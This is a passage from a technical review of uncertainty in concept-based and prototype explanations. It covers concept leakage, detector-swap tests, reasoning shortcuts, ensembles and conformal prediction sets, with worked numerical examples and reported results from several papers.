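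In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace every score to its source. When they trained the model on species-level labels, the patch was near the correct part of the bird in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%. They also blurred the relevant body part and reran a concept embedding model, which computes its scores from the whole photograph. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user who looked at the scores would not have learned why.

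### A probability that depends on a name

The probability that a wing is striped depends on whether the detector's name is right:

P(striped) = P(striped, if the name is right) × P(name is right) + P(striped, if the name is wrong) × P(name is wrong)

Suppose the score for striped wings is 0.95 and there is a 70% chance that the detector responds to striped wings. If it responds to something unrelated, the best estimate is the share of all birds that have striped wings, say 20%. The probability that the bird has striped wings is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.73. Probabilistic concept models are meant to make the 0.95 more accurate, but they do not estimate the 70%.

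A concept detector can be well calibrated even if its name is wrong. Suppose a detector named "striped wings" recognises a species by its head, and 95% of that species have striped wings. A score of 0.95 is then perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs, but the detector gives the same score to the other 5%, even when their plain wings are clearly visible.

### Concept leakage

A score can also follow its concept and carry additional information. Concept leakage means that a concept score contains information about the label that is not part of the concept's meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls this task leakage and defines it with mutual information, I:

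I(concept score; label) > I(true concept; label)

In the related inter-concept leakage, a score contains more information about another concept than the true value of its own concept does.

Suppose there are four equally common species, two with striped wings and two without. Knowing whether the wings are striped gives 1 bit of information about the species. If the stripe detector outputs 0.99 and 0.80 for the two striped species and 0.20 and 0.01 for the others, its score identifies the species exactly, which is 2 bits. The score leaks 1 bit beyond the concept itself, yet concept accuracy is 100% because every score is on the correct side of 0.5.

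Joint training encourages this because it minimises

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ is the weight on concept supervision. Suppose a change in the "striped wing" scores would reduce the label loss by 0.3 and increase the concept loss by 0.5. With λ = 1, the total loss would rise by 0.2, so training would avoid the change. With λ = 0.1, the total would fall by 0.25, and training would favour it.

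Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect by training a linear classifier to identify the species from the concept scores alone. When they added joint training to their patch-based model, this classifier's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. However, training on concept labels alone did not keep species information out of the scores. When a network that sees the whole photograph was trained this way, the classifier identified the species of 72% of birds from its scores.

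Some designs limit leakage by rounding each score to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc restriction. Rounding would remove the extra bit in the four-species example, but on CUB it lowered the classifier's accuracy in a standard joint model only from 69.0% to 68.5%, because the pattern of 112 zeros and ones is enough to identify most species.

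Reporting uncertainty does not prevent leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and ProbCBM, which gives each concept a distribution, leaked the most. Its task leakage was 0.108, compared with 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model. This evidence is limited because each design was trained only once. A low leakage score also does not prove that a concept has the right meaning. If a detector recognises the species from the head and outputs exactly the wing label, its output contains no more information than the label, so its leakage is zero.

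Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because concept lists are usually incomplete. A model whose list omits "scales" may not be able to recognise reptiles unless other scores carry the missing information. He proposes training models to stay accurate when users correct all the concepts, so that leakage does not interfere with corrections. This is a good argument for developers who need accuracy from an incomplete list, but it does not help a reader who takes "striped wing: 0.80" as a statement about the wing, because that score may also carry other information.

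### Swapping detectors between models

If "striped wing" means the same thing in two models, one model's label head should work with the other's concept detector. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test this by training several models independently, pairing each model's detector with the others' label heads, and measuring how much accuracy falls.

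Five models trained jointly on CUB with λ = 1 identified 70.7% of birds when using their own heads and 70.2% when using swapped heads. One detector was weaker than the rest, but it was about equally weak with every head.

They then reduced λ on synthetic pictures, each showing one shape. Ten concepts describe the kind of shape and its colour, size and position. The label is one of five classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The table shows the results for joint training and two methods meant to reduce leakage.

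| λ | Training | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with swapped head | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | Joint | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.1 | Five heads | 100% | 48.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.1 | Five heads and penalty | 100% | 50.5% | 62.3% |
| 0.01 | Joint | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | Five heads | 100% | 27.1% | 52.9% |
| 0.01 | Five heads and penalty | 100% | 29.5% | 52.9% |

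With weak supervision, each joint model encoded information in its ten scores in a way that only its own head could use. The models predicted the label almost perfectly, but the concept names had become almost meaningless. Every picture has exactly four of the ten concepts, so a detector that always output "absent" would agree with the true concepts 60% of the time, more often than the joint models did at either low-supervision setting.

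The first remedy trains one detector with five label heads, so that the detector cannot adapt to a single head. Linear heads that receive the same scores would all converge on the same solution, so each head receives the scores with a random 20% set to zero. The second remedy penalizes label loss that depends heavily on concepts that the detector often gets wrong or that separately trained detectors predict differently. At λ = 0.1, these methods nearly doubled the swapped accuracy. But agreement with the true concepts rose only to 62.3%, barely better than always predicting "absent", so most of the intended meaning was still missing, and full concept supervision worked far better.

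Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also used permutation tests to check whether the CUB heads depend on which concepts are present or only on how many, which could be enough if some species have more concepts than others. In one test, they gave each head the true concept labels in a scrambled order, so that "striped wing" might take the place of "red head". In another, they shuffled each concept's values between photographs, which kept every concept as common as before but broke up the combinations. Accuracy fell from 98–100% to about 0.5% in both tests, which is chance for 200 species, so the heads do depend on particular combinations of concepts. They did not run these tests on the synthetic models, where the names had failed. The tests also use true labels as input, so they don't show what the detectors respond to.

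The swap test has a similar limit. If accuracy collapses, the two models use at least one concept differently, so at least one of them is not using it as named. If accuracy holds, the models use the concepts in the same way, but that way may be wrong. For example, five detectors that all infer wing stripes from the head would pass. Given the audit's findings about heads, the good result on CUB is stronger evidence that the models are consistent with each other than that they use the concepts as named.

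### Reasoning shortcuts

Some models learn concepts without concept labels. A developer supplies logical rules that connect concepts to output labels, and the network learns concepts that make the rules give the right answers. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two still predicts "stop" correctly every time. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which concepts with the wrong meaning fit the output labels as well as the intended ones.

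One of their datasets, MNIST-Half, shows how the ambiguity arises. The network sees pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only from their sums. The training pairs are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1, but three assignments fit the others:

| Image of a 2 | Image of a 3 | Image of a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| read as 2 | read as 3 | read as 4 |
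| read as 3 | read as 2 | read as 3 |
| read as 4 | read as 1 | read as 2 |

The training data give no reason to prefer the first row. Without other evidence, a well-calibrated model would give each reading a probability of ⅓.

A single network usually cannot do this. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains that networks that predict each concept independently commit to one assignment. If such a network gave each reading in the table a probability of ⅓, it would combine readings from different rows. Of the nine combinations for an image of a 2 and a 3, only three add up to 5, so the correct sum would get a probability of ⅓. An ensemble avoids this because each member can use one row consistently. All the members then predict 5, while their disagreement about the digits shows that the digits are uncertain.

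BEARS trains such an ensemble one member at a time. Each new member maximises

log-probability of the label + γ₁ × difference from the ensemble + γ₂ × entropy of its concepts

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new member's concept probabilities and the average over all members so far, including the new one, and it is zero if the two are identical. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the last two terms. If they are too small, the members converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too large, some members fit the labels badly.

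Marconato and colleagues applied BEARS to DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural network with logical rules. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog's expected calibration error was 0.02 for the sums but 0.69 for the digits, so users could not detect the problem with the digits from its confidence in the sums. BEARS reduced the error for the digits to 0.37. An ordinary ensemble and a version with ProbCBM's concept distributions each reached only 0.64. Randomly switching off parts of one trained network left the error at 0.69, probably because small variations of a network tend to use the same shortcut. On dashcam images, BEARS reduced the calibration error for the concepts from 0.84 to 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the ProbCBM version.

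These are large improvements, but errors of 0.37 and 0.58 still indicate poor calibration. Even so, the uncertainty estimates can help in choosing which concept labels to collect. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. When the requests were based on DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than with random requests.

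The problem is harder when the model also has to learn the rules, as concept bottleneck models do. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe a model that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. In the training pairs, an even digit never comes before an odd one. The model can therefore reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and subtract the second from the first. The concepts and the rule are both wrong, but together they give the right answer for every training pair. They fail for a 2 followed by a 3, where the result is −1. Bortolotti and colleagues show that the number of such solutions can grow exponentially, and that common remedies often fail to remove them.

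### Prototypes that do not match what people see

A prototype has no name, so users infer its meaning from its picture. If a network matches a bird's head to a prototype of a head, users will assume that the match is based on similarities a person could see. Chen and colleagues supported this assumption for ProtoPNet by showing that the image patches nearest to a prototype generally share one meaning, such as the head of a black-footed albatross.

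In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. They changed pixel values in parts of a photograph by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, choosing the changes to move a prototype's best match. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but after the change it matched the stomach with an even higher similarity. People could not see the change, and the network still predicted the correct species.

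Their other experiment needed no deliberate attack. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 unchanged. When they gave the network an uncompressed photograph of a species it had seen only in compressed images, it scored the photograph as much less similar to the prototype than the compressed version, although the two looked nearly the same. Accuracy also fell. The network had learned to use traces of compression, while the explanation showed what looked like an ordinary part of a bird. A hospital could face the same problem if most of its images of one disease came from one scanner.

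Hoffmann and colleagues trained one network for each of three encoders and presented selected examples, so their work shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are. They also say that ProtoPNet's explanations usually make sense to people. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

A distribution over prototypes, as in Prob-PSENN, would not reveal this gap, because an encoder that responds to compression affects every sampled distance.

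### When every member learns the same cue

An ensemble can help show that detectors have learned the wrong meaning for a concept if its members make different mistakes. In one CUB photograph of a groove-billed ani, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's five detectors scored "grey legs" at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Their disagreement amounts to about 0.68 bits of epistemic uncertainty, which is a clear warning, and the model did misidentify the bird.

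Suppose that nearly every bird with striped wings in the training set was photographed over water, and five detectors learn to predict "striped wing" from the water. For a plain-winged bird over water, all five give "striped wing" a score of 0.95. Because the scores are identical, the mutual information is zero, so the ensemble's measured epistemic uncertainty is zero even though the prediction is wrong. If two of the five had learned to use the wing pattern and gave 0.05 instead, the mutual information would be about 0.69 bits. Adding members helps only if some of them are likely to learn a different cue. If each of the five had an independent 50% chance of learning to rely on water, all five would do so in about 3% of ensembles. With a 99% chance, all five would do so in about 95%.

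Experiments suggest that independently trained networks can be very likely to rely on the same cue when it is much simpler than the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), such networks learned essentially the same decision boundary and misclassified the same examples when the data had one simplest feature. When several features were equally simple, different networks relied on different ones. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports that changing the random seed, network design or training settings, as ordinary ensembles do, did not remove the preference for simple cues.

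Disagreement between detectors may still reveal a shared cue when an image lacks it. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles of three networks on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the class. On uncoloured digits, the networks often made confident but conflicting predictions, and the mutual information was close to its maximum. When the cue was subtler, a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks came to agree again later in training. Disagreement might therefore flag a striped wing photographed against a blank wall, where the cue is missing. It is unlikely to flag a plain wing over water, because that image contains the cue.

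This also makes the problem hard to fix by collecting labels for uncertain cases. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier trained on photographs of water birds over water and land birds over land can be confidently wrong when bird and background do not match. A developer who asks for labels only where the classifier is uncertain will miss many of these photographs. The paper proposes averaging the uncertainty over all the photographs from one source, such as a region or camera, and labelling photographs from the sources with the highest averages. An unfamiliar source can have a high average even if the classifier is confident about many of its misleading photographs.

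Training members to disagree, as BEARS does, would not necessarily help here. BEARS measures disagreement on the training images, and in MNIST-Half the digits in those images are unlabelled, so members can disagree about them. If the images have concept labels, and water and striped wings almost always occur together, a water detector and a striped-wing detector must give nearly the same scores on them. The members would have to disagree on other images that show one cue without the other.

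Ensemble members can also make the same error because they share inputs or labels. CREDENCE's five heads share one encoder, and Steerling-8B's named concepts come from one trained annotator, so retraining either model with the same encoder or annotator could repeat the same mistake. Penaloza and colleagues found that wrong concept labels can reduce performance by as much as 25%. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, every detector trained on them will tend to learn the same wrong meaning.

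Concept models have some protection against background cues. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species one kind of background in training and another in testing, and concept bottleneck models did better than standard networks. Species with the same concept appeared against different backgrounds, so the background did not reliably predict the concept. This protection disappears if all the species with striped wings live on water. A developer can check for this problem by replacing the water with forest in a set of photographs and leaving the birds unchanged. If the "striped wing" scores fall, the detectors are using the background, even if they agreed closely on the original photographs.

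## Sets of explanations with a coverage guarantee

Five detectors can agree and all be wrong, and the intervals CREDENCE builds from its five heads have no guaranteed coverage. Conformal prediction instead turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method works with any model, even a bad one, because it bases the size of the sets on the model's errors on labelled cases held back from training.

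### A cut-off from held-out errors

The method scores how badly a candidate answer fits a case. For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the probability it gives the candidate. Suppose a developer holds back 99 labelled photographs and computes the score of the true species in each. To allow an error rate of 10%, the developer sorts these scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new photograph contains every species with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

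The true species in the new photograph also has a score, although nobody knows it. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the true species. For n calibration scores and an allowed error of ε, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

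k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With only eight scores and an allowed error of 10%, k is 9. There is no ninth score, so the set has to include every species.

This argument requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The model does not have to be accurate. A classifier that gave random probabilities to CUB's 200 species would also reach 90% coverage, but with about 180 species in each set. Coverage is therefore informative only alongside set size.

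Zhang and colleagues score each class by the distance between a photograph's concept scores and the list of concepts expected for that class. If a photograph is far from every list, its set is empty, and they treat this as a reason to reject the photograph. The guarantee covers only the label, so the concepts shown to the user could still be wrong.

### Sets of concepts

To cover the explanation itself, Qian and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the concepts of an already trained model. In their method, unSENN, a candidate answer is a whole list of concepts, with

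score = sum of (1 − p) over the concepts on the list + λ × sum of p over the others

Here p is the model's score for a concept, between 0 and 1. The constant λ sets how much to penalize the list for leaving out concepts with high scores. Qian and colleagues set λ to 0 in their experiments.

Suppose a user wants the two main concepts in a photograph, and the model gives "red head" 0.9, "barred back" 0.7 and "black wing" 0.65. With λ = 0, the list "red head, barred back" scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, "red head, black wing" scores 0.45, and "barred back, black wing" scores 0.65. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves the first two lists in the set. The user learns that the red head belongs in the explanation and that the second concept could be either the barred back or the black wing.

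Qian and colleagues use the ranking argument above to prove that the set contains the true list with probability at least 1 − ε. They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs of 100 kinds of things (CIFAR-100). The table shows how often the sets missed the true concept. The naive method adds concepts in order of probability until their total reaches 1 − ε.

| Allowed error | MNIST, unSENN / naive | CIFAR-100, unSENN / naive |
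|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.047 / 0.003 | 0.044 / 0.073 |
| 0.10 | 0.094 / 0.003 | 0.091 / 0.100 |
| 0.15 | 0.139 / 0.004 | 0.137 / 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 0.174 / 0.005 | 0.177 / 0.136 |

unSENN stayed just below the allowed error every time. The naive method exceeded it on CIFAR-100 at the strictest level and made far fewer errors than allowed on MNIST, which usually means that the sets are larger than necessary.

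However, these explanations were very simple. In the MNIST task, the model predicts whether a digit is 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 or 8–9, and the concept is the digit itself. In the CIFAR-100 task, it predicts one of 20 groups, and the concept is the class within the group, so "baby" explains "people". Every image has exactly one true concept, which is just a finer label. With λ = 0, the score then reduces to 1 − p, the usual score for a classifier, so the experiment is ordinary conformal classification with 10 or 100 labels. It confirms the coverage that the theorem guarantees, but it does not show how large the sets become when a photograph has dozens of concepts.

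### Several concepts at once

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, test models with several concepts per input. They build a separate conformal set for each concept and combine the sets. The chance that at least one set is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, so to keep the overall error within β for k concepts, each set may be wrong with probability at most β/k.

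For long lists, this requires many calibration photographs and can produce very large combined sets. With CUB's 112 concepts and β = 10%, each set may be wrong for only 0.09% of photographs. By the formula for k, a developer would need at least 1,119 calibration photographs before any of these sets could rule anything out. If 20 concepts remained undecided for a photograph, the combined set would contain 2²⁰ lists, about a million.

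Bortolotti and colleagues' method, COCOCO, shortens the sets for models whose labels follow from their concepts by known rules. It also builds a conformal set of labels, then removes every combination of concepts that leads to none of these labels and every label that none of the combinations leads to. The table shows the results for the concepts, with an allowed error of 10% for each of the two original sets.

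| Data | Model's single best guess correct | Combinations in the set, before / after | Coverage, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 47% | 5.30 / 2.90 | 91% / 83% |
| Photographs with visual attributes (RIVAL-10) | 43% | 6.33 / 5.85 | 92% / 84% |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 18% | 75.06 / 53.49 | 90% / 83% |
| Pairs of digits | 13% | 100 / 12.13 | 100% / 90% |

The restaurant reviews have only four concepts, but a set that reliably contains the true combination has dozens of members. Such a set fairly reflects the model's high uncertainty, but few readers would call it an explanation. Removing inconsistent combinations shrinks the set but also reduces coverage, because the true combination may be removed if the label set misses the true label. When the rules are correct, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

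A developer can also fix the size of the sets and report the coverage. For the chest x-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues allowed at most two labels and five combinations of concepts. The sets contained the true combination 89% of the time, compared with a guaranteed average of 77%.

The digit model had learned from labels alone, in a task designed to produce reasoning shortcuts. Calibration against the true digits showed that the model's digit scores were nearly useless, so before the removal step its sets contained all 100 possible pairs of digits. But calibration can reveal this problem only if someone has labelled the concepts in the calibration set. If a developer calibrated on CUB's species-level labels, the sets would cover the attributes typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows them.

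### From true concepts to the true label

unSENN also produces a set of labels. It starts from the model's concept scores for the new image and includes a label if some change to these scores, with a total size no larger than the cut-off, would make the model predict that label. Qian and colleagues search for such changes with a technique developed for adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that alter a network's output. They state a theorem that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

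The theorem also needs the premise that correct concepts yield the correct label. The published proof shows that the calibration scores are exchangeable and then applies the ranking argument, but it never connects the true concepts to the true label. If the label predictor outputs "people" whatever the concepts are, the label set is always {people}. CIFAR-100's 20 groups are equally common, so that set contains the true label 5% of the time, even if every concept is correct.

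Bortolotti and colleagues call the missing premise deductive soundness, and prove a weaker guarantee for models that lack it:

probability that the label set contains the true label ≥ (1 − β) × δ

Here the label set contains every label that follows from a combination in the concept set, and δ is the probability that the label set includes the true label when the concept set includes the true concepts. In RIVAL-10, dogs and horses have the same listed attributes, as do cars and trucks, so even perfect concepts identify only 80% of the classes. With δ = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the guarantee is 72%. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that soundness may fail when a model learns from data how to map concepts to labels, as concept bottleneck models do.

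unSENN's results on CIFAR-100 suggest that its label guarantee failed in practice. With an allowed error of 10%, Qian and colleagues report a "label coverage" of 84.7% and an average set size of 1.03. They count an image as covered only if its set contains the true label and nothing else, so ordinary coverage could be higher. But a set always contains the model's own prediction, which requires no change to the scores. An average size of 1.03 therefore means that at most about 3% of the sets had extra labels. Even if all of those contained the true label, coverage was at most about 88%, below the promised 90%. Errors in the step from concepts to labels could explain the shortfall, and so could a search that failed to find some of the permitted changes.

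On MNIST, unSENN's sets contained the true label 98.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary conformal predictor that ignored the concepts. Qian and colleagues present this as an advantage, but the ordinary predictor met its 90% target, and its sets averaged 0.90 labels because some were empty. unSENN's sets averaged 1.00 label, so they contained little more than the model's own prediction. Reporting that prediction alone would have given about the same coverage, since the model's accuracy is roughly 98.8%.

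### Prototypes without a true explanation

For prototype networks, calibration images have no true explanation. There is no correct distance between a handwritten 4 and a prototype, because the network learns both the prototype and the space in which it measures distance. Qian and colleagues therefore base the score on the label, defining it as the smallest total change to an image's distances that would make the network predict the true label confidently.

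Suppose a network has one woodpecker prototype and one crow prototype and predicts the label of the nearer one. A photograph of a woodpecker lies at distance 5 from the woodpecker prototype and 4 from the crow prototype, so the network predicts "crow". Changing the distances by slightly more than 1 in total would make it predict "woodpecker". If a confident prediction of "woodpecker" required a total change of 1.2 and the cut-off were 1.5, the set would contain both labels.

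This guarantee does not need the premise about correct concepts, because the calibration scores use the true labels. If the search works, the label guarantee is better founded than the one for concept models. But it covers only the label, and gives no probability that the photograph resembles a woodpecker prototype or that this resemblance is a good reason for the prediction. On MNIST, the sets had an average size of 1.00 and a label coverage of 98.4%, the same as the network's accuracy, so they added almost nothing even about the label.

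### The explanation of the best model

Marx et al. target the explanation of whichever model of a given kind has the lowest expected loss on new data. This target doesn't depend on human concept labels. It suits a scientist who wants to know which features predict rainfall, rather than an auditor who wants to know what a deployed model does.

Their first method keeps every model whose training loss is close to the lowest, like a Rashomon set, but derives the margin from theory. Suppose that, with 95% probability, every model's training loss is within ε of its expected loss. The best model, the one with the lowest expected loss, then has a training loss at most 2ε above the lowest training loss, because each of the two models contributes an error of at most ε. The range of explanations among all models within 2ε therefore contains the best model's explanation with at least 95% probability.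 A second method samples models from an exact posterior and takes quantiles of their explanations.

The conformal method is for models whose posterior is too hard to sample from. It needs calibration cases with known true explanations, which real datasets do not provide, so Marx et al. create them:

1. They draw a model at random from a prior distribution and treat it as the truth.
2. They use it to generate new labels for the real inputs.
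3. They train a second model on these labels.
4. They measure the distance between the explanations of the two models.

Repeating this 100 times gives 100 scores. For 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 96th smallest score. The final set contains every explanation within that distance of the one from the model trained on the real labels.

All three methods were tested on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The explanations were the Shapley values of linear models. A naive method fitted 100 models and used the variation in their explanations. The last column shows coverage when the methods assumed the wrong average for the true weights.

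| Method | Coverage (target 95%) | Average width | Coverage with a wrong prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50.7% | 0.25 | no prior |
| All near-optimal models | 100% | 3.93 | no prior |
| Posterior | 95.0% | 0.97 | 75.1% |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 | 98.7% |

The naive intervals were narrow and missed the truth about half the time, which matters for anyone who measures explanatory uncertainty by refitting a model. In a similar example, one feature determined the outcome and a second was nearly a copy of the first. The fitted models consistently underestimated the first feature's importance.

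The conformal guarantee holds on average over models drawn from the prior, so it does not ensure 95% coverage for a scientist's particular dataset. A wrong prior can in principle invalidate the guarantee, although here a wrong prior only made the intervals slightly wider. Marx et al. could check coverage only in simulations, where they knew the true model. They also found it difficult to choose a meaningful prior for a neural network's parameters. For networks trained on MNIST, the intervals became negligible at 10,000 training images. This might be because good networks agree, or because of the choice of prior.

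### Words that people mark and regions that a model needs

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) asked three language models of the time to state their confidence in their explanations. They found that the stated confidence was nearly always high and not reliable. The consistency of a model's explanations across rewordings of a question was more informative, but it has no coverage guarantee.

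Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, provide one for a narrower kind of explanation, a set of important words from a medical question. The target is the set of words that human annotators marked as essential. The language model gives each word an importance score from 0 to 1, and the method keeps all words above a threshold. For an allowed loss of α and n calibration questions, it chooses the threshold so that

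average share of marked words missed ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

The subtracted term allows for the new question's set missing every marked word. With α = 0.45 and 99 calibration questions, the average share missed across them must be at most 0.444. This guarantees that the sets for new questions miss, on average, at most 45% of the marked words.

Li and Huai tested lenient allowed losses of 0.45 and 0.8. At 0.45, the sets could meet the guarantee by containing every marked word for 55% of questions and none for the rest. The observed losses were at or below the allowed levels, and in one test at 0.45 the sets had about three words on average. Li and Huai describe the sets as correct explanations, but the guarantee does not limit how many unmarked words a set contains. It also holds even if the importance scores are poor, because a low enough threshold includes the whole question. Most importantly,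 the guarantee is about the words that annotators consider essential, so it would still hold if a model chose its answer because of a misleading cue in the question.

In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) look for a region of a photograph that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. This target concerns the model itself, so they can test a region without human explanations, by blanking out the rest of the photograph and running the model again. For each calibration photograph, they find the highest attribution threshold at which the parts above it still produce the original prediction. They then choose a threshold low enough to preserve the prediction for the desired share of photographs.

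Their guarantee also assumes that once part of the photograph produces the prediction, adding more of the photograph never changes it. Suppose a dog's head alone produces "dog" at a high threshold, but the lower, calibrated threshold also includes the sofa behind it, and the network then predicts "cat". The calibrated threshold fails even though the higher one worked. Where the assumption holds, the region is sufficient for the prediction, but it need not be a good reason for it, since a region showing only a sofa counts as correct if the network recognises dogs by their sofas.

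### An average over similar cases

Coverage of 90% is an average, so coverage can differ greatly between inputs. Suppose 90% of photographs are clear and their sets contain the true concepts 98% of the time, while the other 10% are blurred and their sets contain them only 18% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90, but this figure would badly mislead a user with a blurred photograph. Coverage for particular kinds of input is a stronger requirement, which the next section discusses.

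The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. A developer has only one calibration set, and its cut-off may be too low or too high by chance. For a target of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 continuous scores per set and about 0.3 points with 9,999.

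A larger calibration set does not help if new cases differ from the calibration cases. For example, if a "striped wing" detector responds to water, the sets can reach 90% coverage on photographs like those used for calibration and still miss the truth for almost every plain-winged bird over water. If such birds become more common after deployment, coverage falls, and the developer will not see this without new concept labels.

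Li and Huai found a similar problem when they added noise to medical questions, with losses often exceeding the allowed level. To fix this, they assumed that noise replaces at most a fixed number of words with synonyms, and they gave each word the highest importance score it could have under any such replacement. This kept losses within the allowed level and made the sets only slightly larger. The guarantee does not cover other changes, such as questions from a medical specialty missing from the calibration set.

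## What calibrated uncertainty about explanations would require

Calibration can be defined for explanations as it is for predictions if we treat an explanation as a set of statements, such as "the head is red" or "without the red head, the label would change", each with its own probability. For every p, a fraction p of the statements assigned probability p should be true. Researchers have measured calibration for concept scores, as Marconato and colleagues did with BEARS, but rarely for statements about what a prediction depends on.

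Some numbers are easy to check because they imply a frequency. For example, Prob-PSENN's percentile should exceed 0.95 for 5% of ordinary images, but it did so for up to 19.8%. It is harder to decide what would make a statement in an explanation true.

### A target and a rule for agreement

A probability means little unless the developer states what it is about. Consider the two woodpecker models from earlier, one of which uses only red heads and the other only barred backs. The statement "the label rests on the red head" should have a probability of 1 if it is about the first model, but 0.5 if it is about which single marking the data favour, because the data favour neither. A system that displayed 0.5 without stating which it meant would mislead an auditor, who wants to know what the deployed model does.

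Before scoring anything, the developer also has to decide when two explanations count as agreeing. Suppose a system produces lists of three main features and gives each list an 80% probability of being correct. If 60% of the lists match the true list exactly and 90% share at least two features with it, the system is overconfident if agreement requires an exact match and underconfident if two shared features are enough.

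Calibration is also different from precision. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents EAGLE, a method whose 90% credible intervals for feature scores were consistently narrower than those of BayesLIME and a related method on examples from two tabular datasets. The paper treats the narrower intervals as a sign of lower uncertainty, but they are an advantage only if they still contain the right score 90% of the time. In the simulation by Marx et al., the naive method had by far the narrowest intervals, and they missed the true value about half the time.

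### Right on average, wrong in each group

Suppose a concept model assigns 80% confidence to 1,000 statements, and 800 of them are true. It is calibrated on average. But 500 of the statements concern easy cases, such as the colour of a clearly visible head, and 95% of these are true. The other 500 concern hard cases, such as a partly hidden wing, and only 65% of these are true. The 80% confidence is therefore 15 points too low for the easy cases and 15 points too high for the hard ones.

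This affects which statements a user should check. Suppose checking a statement takes 1 unit of effort and acting on a false one wastes 4, so a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 25%. A user who sees 80% for every statement checks nothing and wastes 200 × 4 = 800 units on the errors. A user who sees 95% for the easy statements and 65% for the hard ones checks the 500 hard ones and misses only the 25 errors among the easy ones, for a total of 500 + 25 × 4 = 600 units. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated on average, so the more useful set would not score better on a test of average calibration.

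Easy cases can also hide a serious error. If a model overstates the probability of 1,000 statements by 15 percentage points, its expected calibration error is 15%. Adding 9,000 statements about obviously absent concepts, all of which the model correctly gives a probability of zero, lowers the error to 1.5%. The easy zeros in CUB-S made its workers look better calibrated in the same way.

Calibration within groups needs far more data. To estimate a frequency near 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 250 independent statements. Doing this for all 112 of CUB's concepts would take about 28,000 checked statements at a single level of confidence. CUB-S has only 178 annotations for each group of concepts, spread over all levels. The developer therefore has to choose a few groups that matter. Users must be able to recognise these groups without knowing the truth, so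 the developer could use photographs in which the wing is partly hidden but not photographs that the model gets wrong. The groups also can't be too small, because the frequency in a group with one case can only be 0 or 1.

### Probabilities that fit the label

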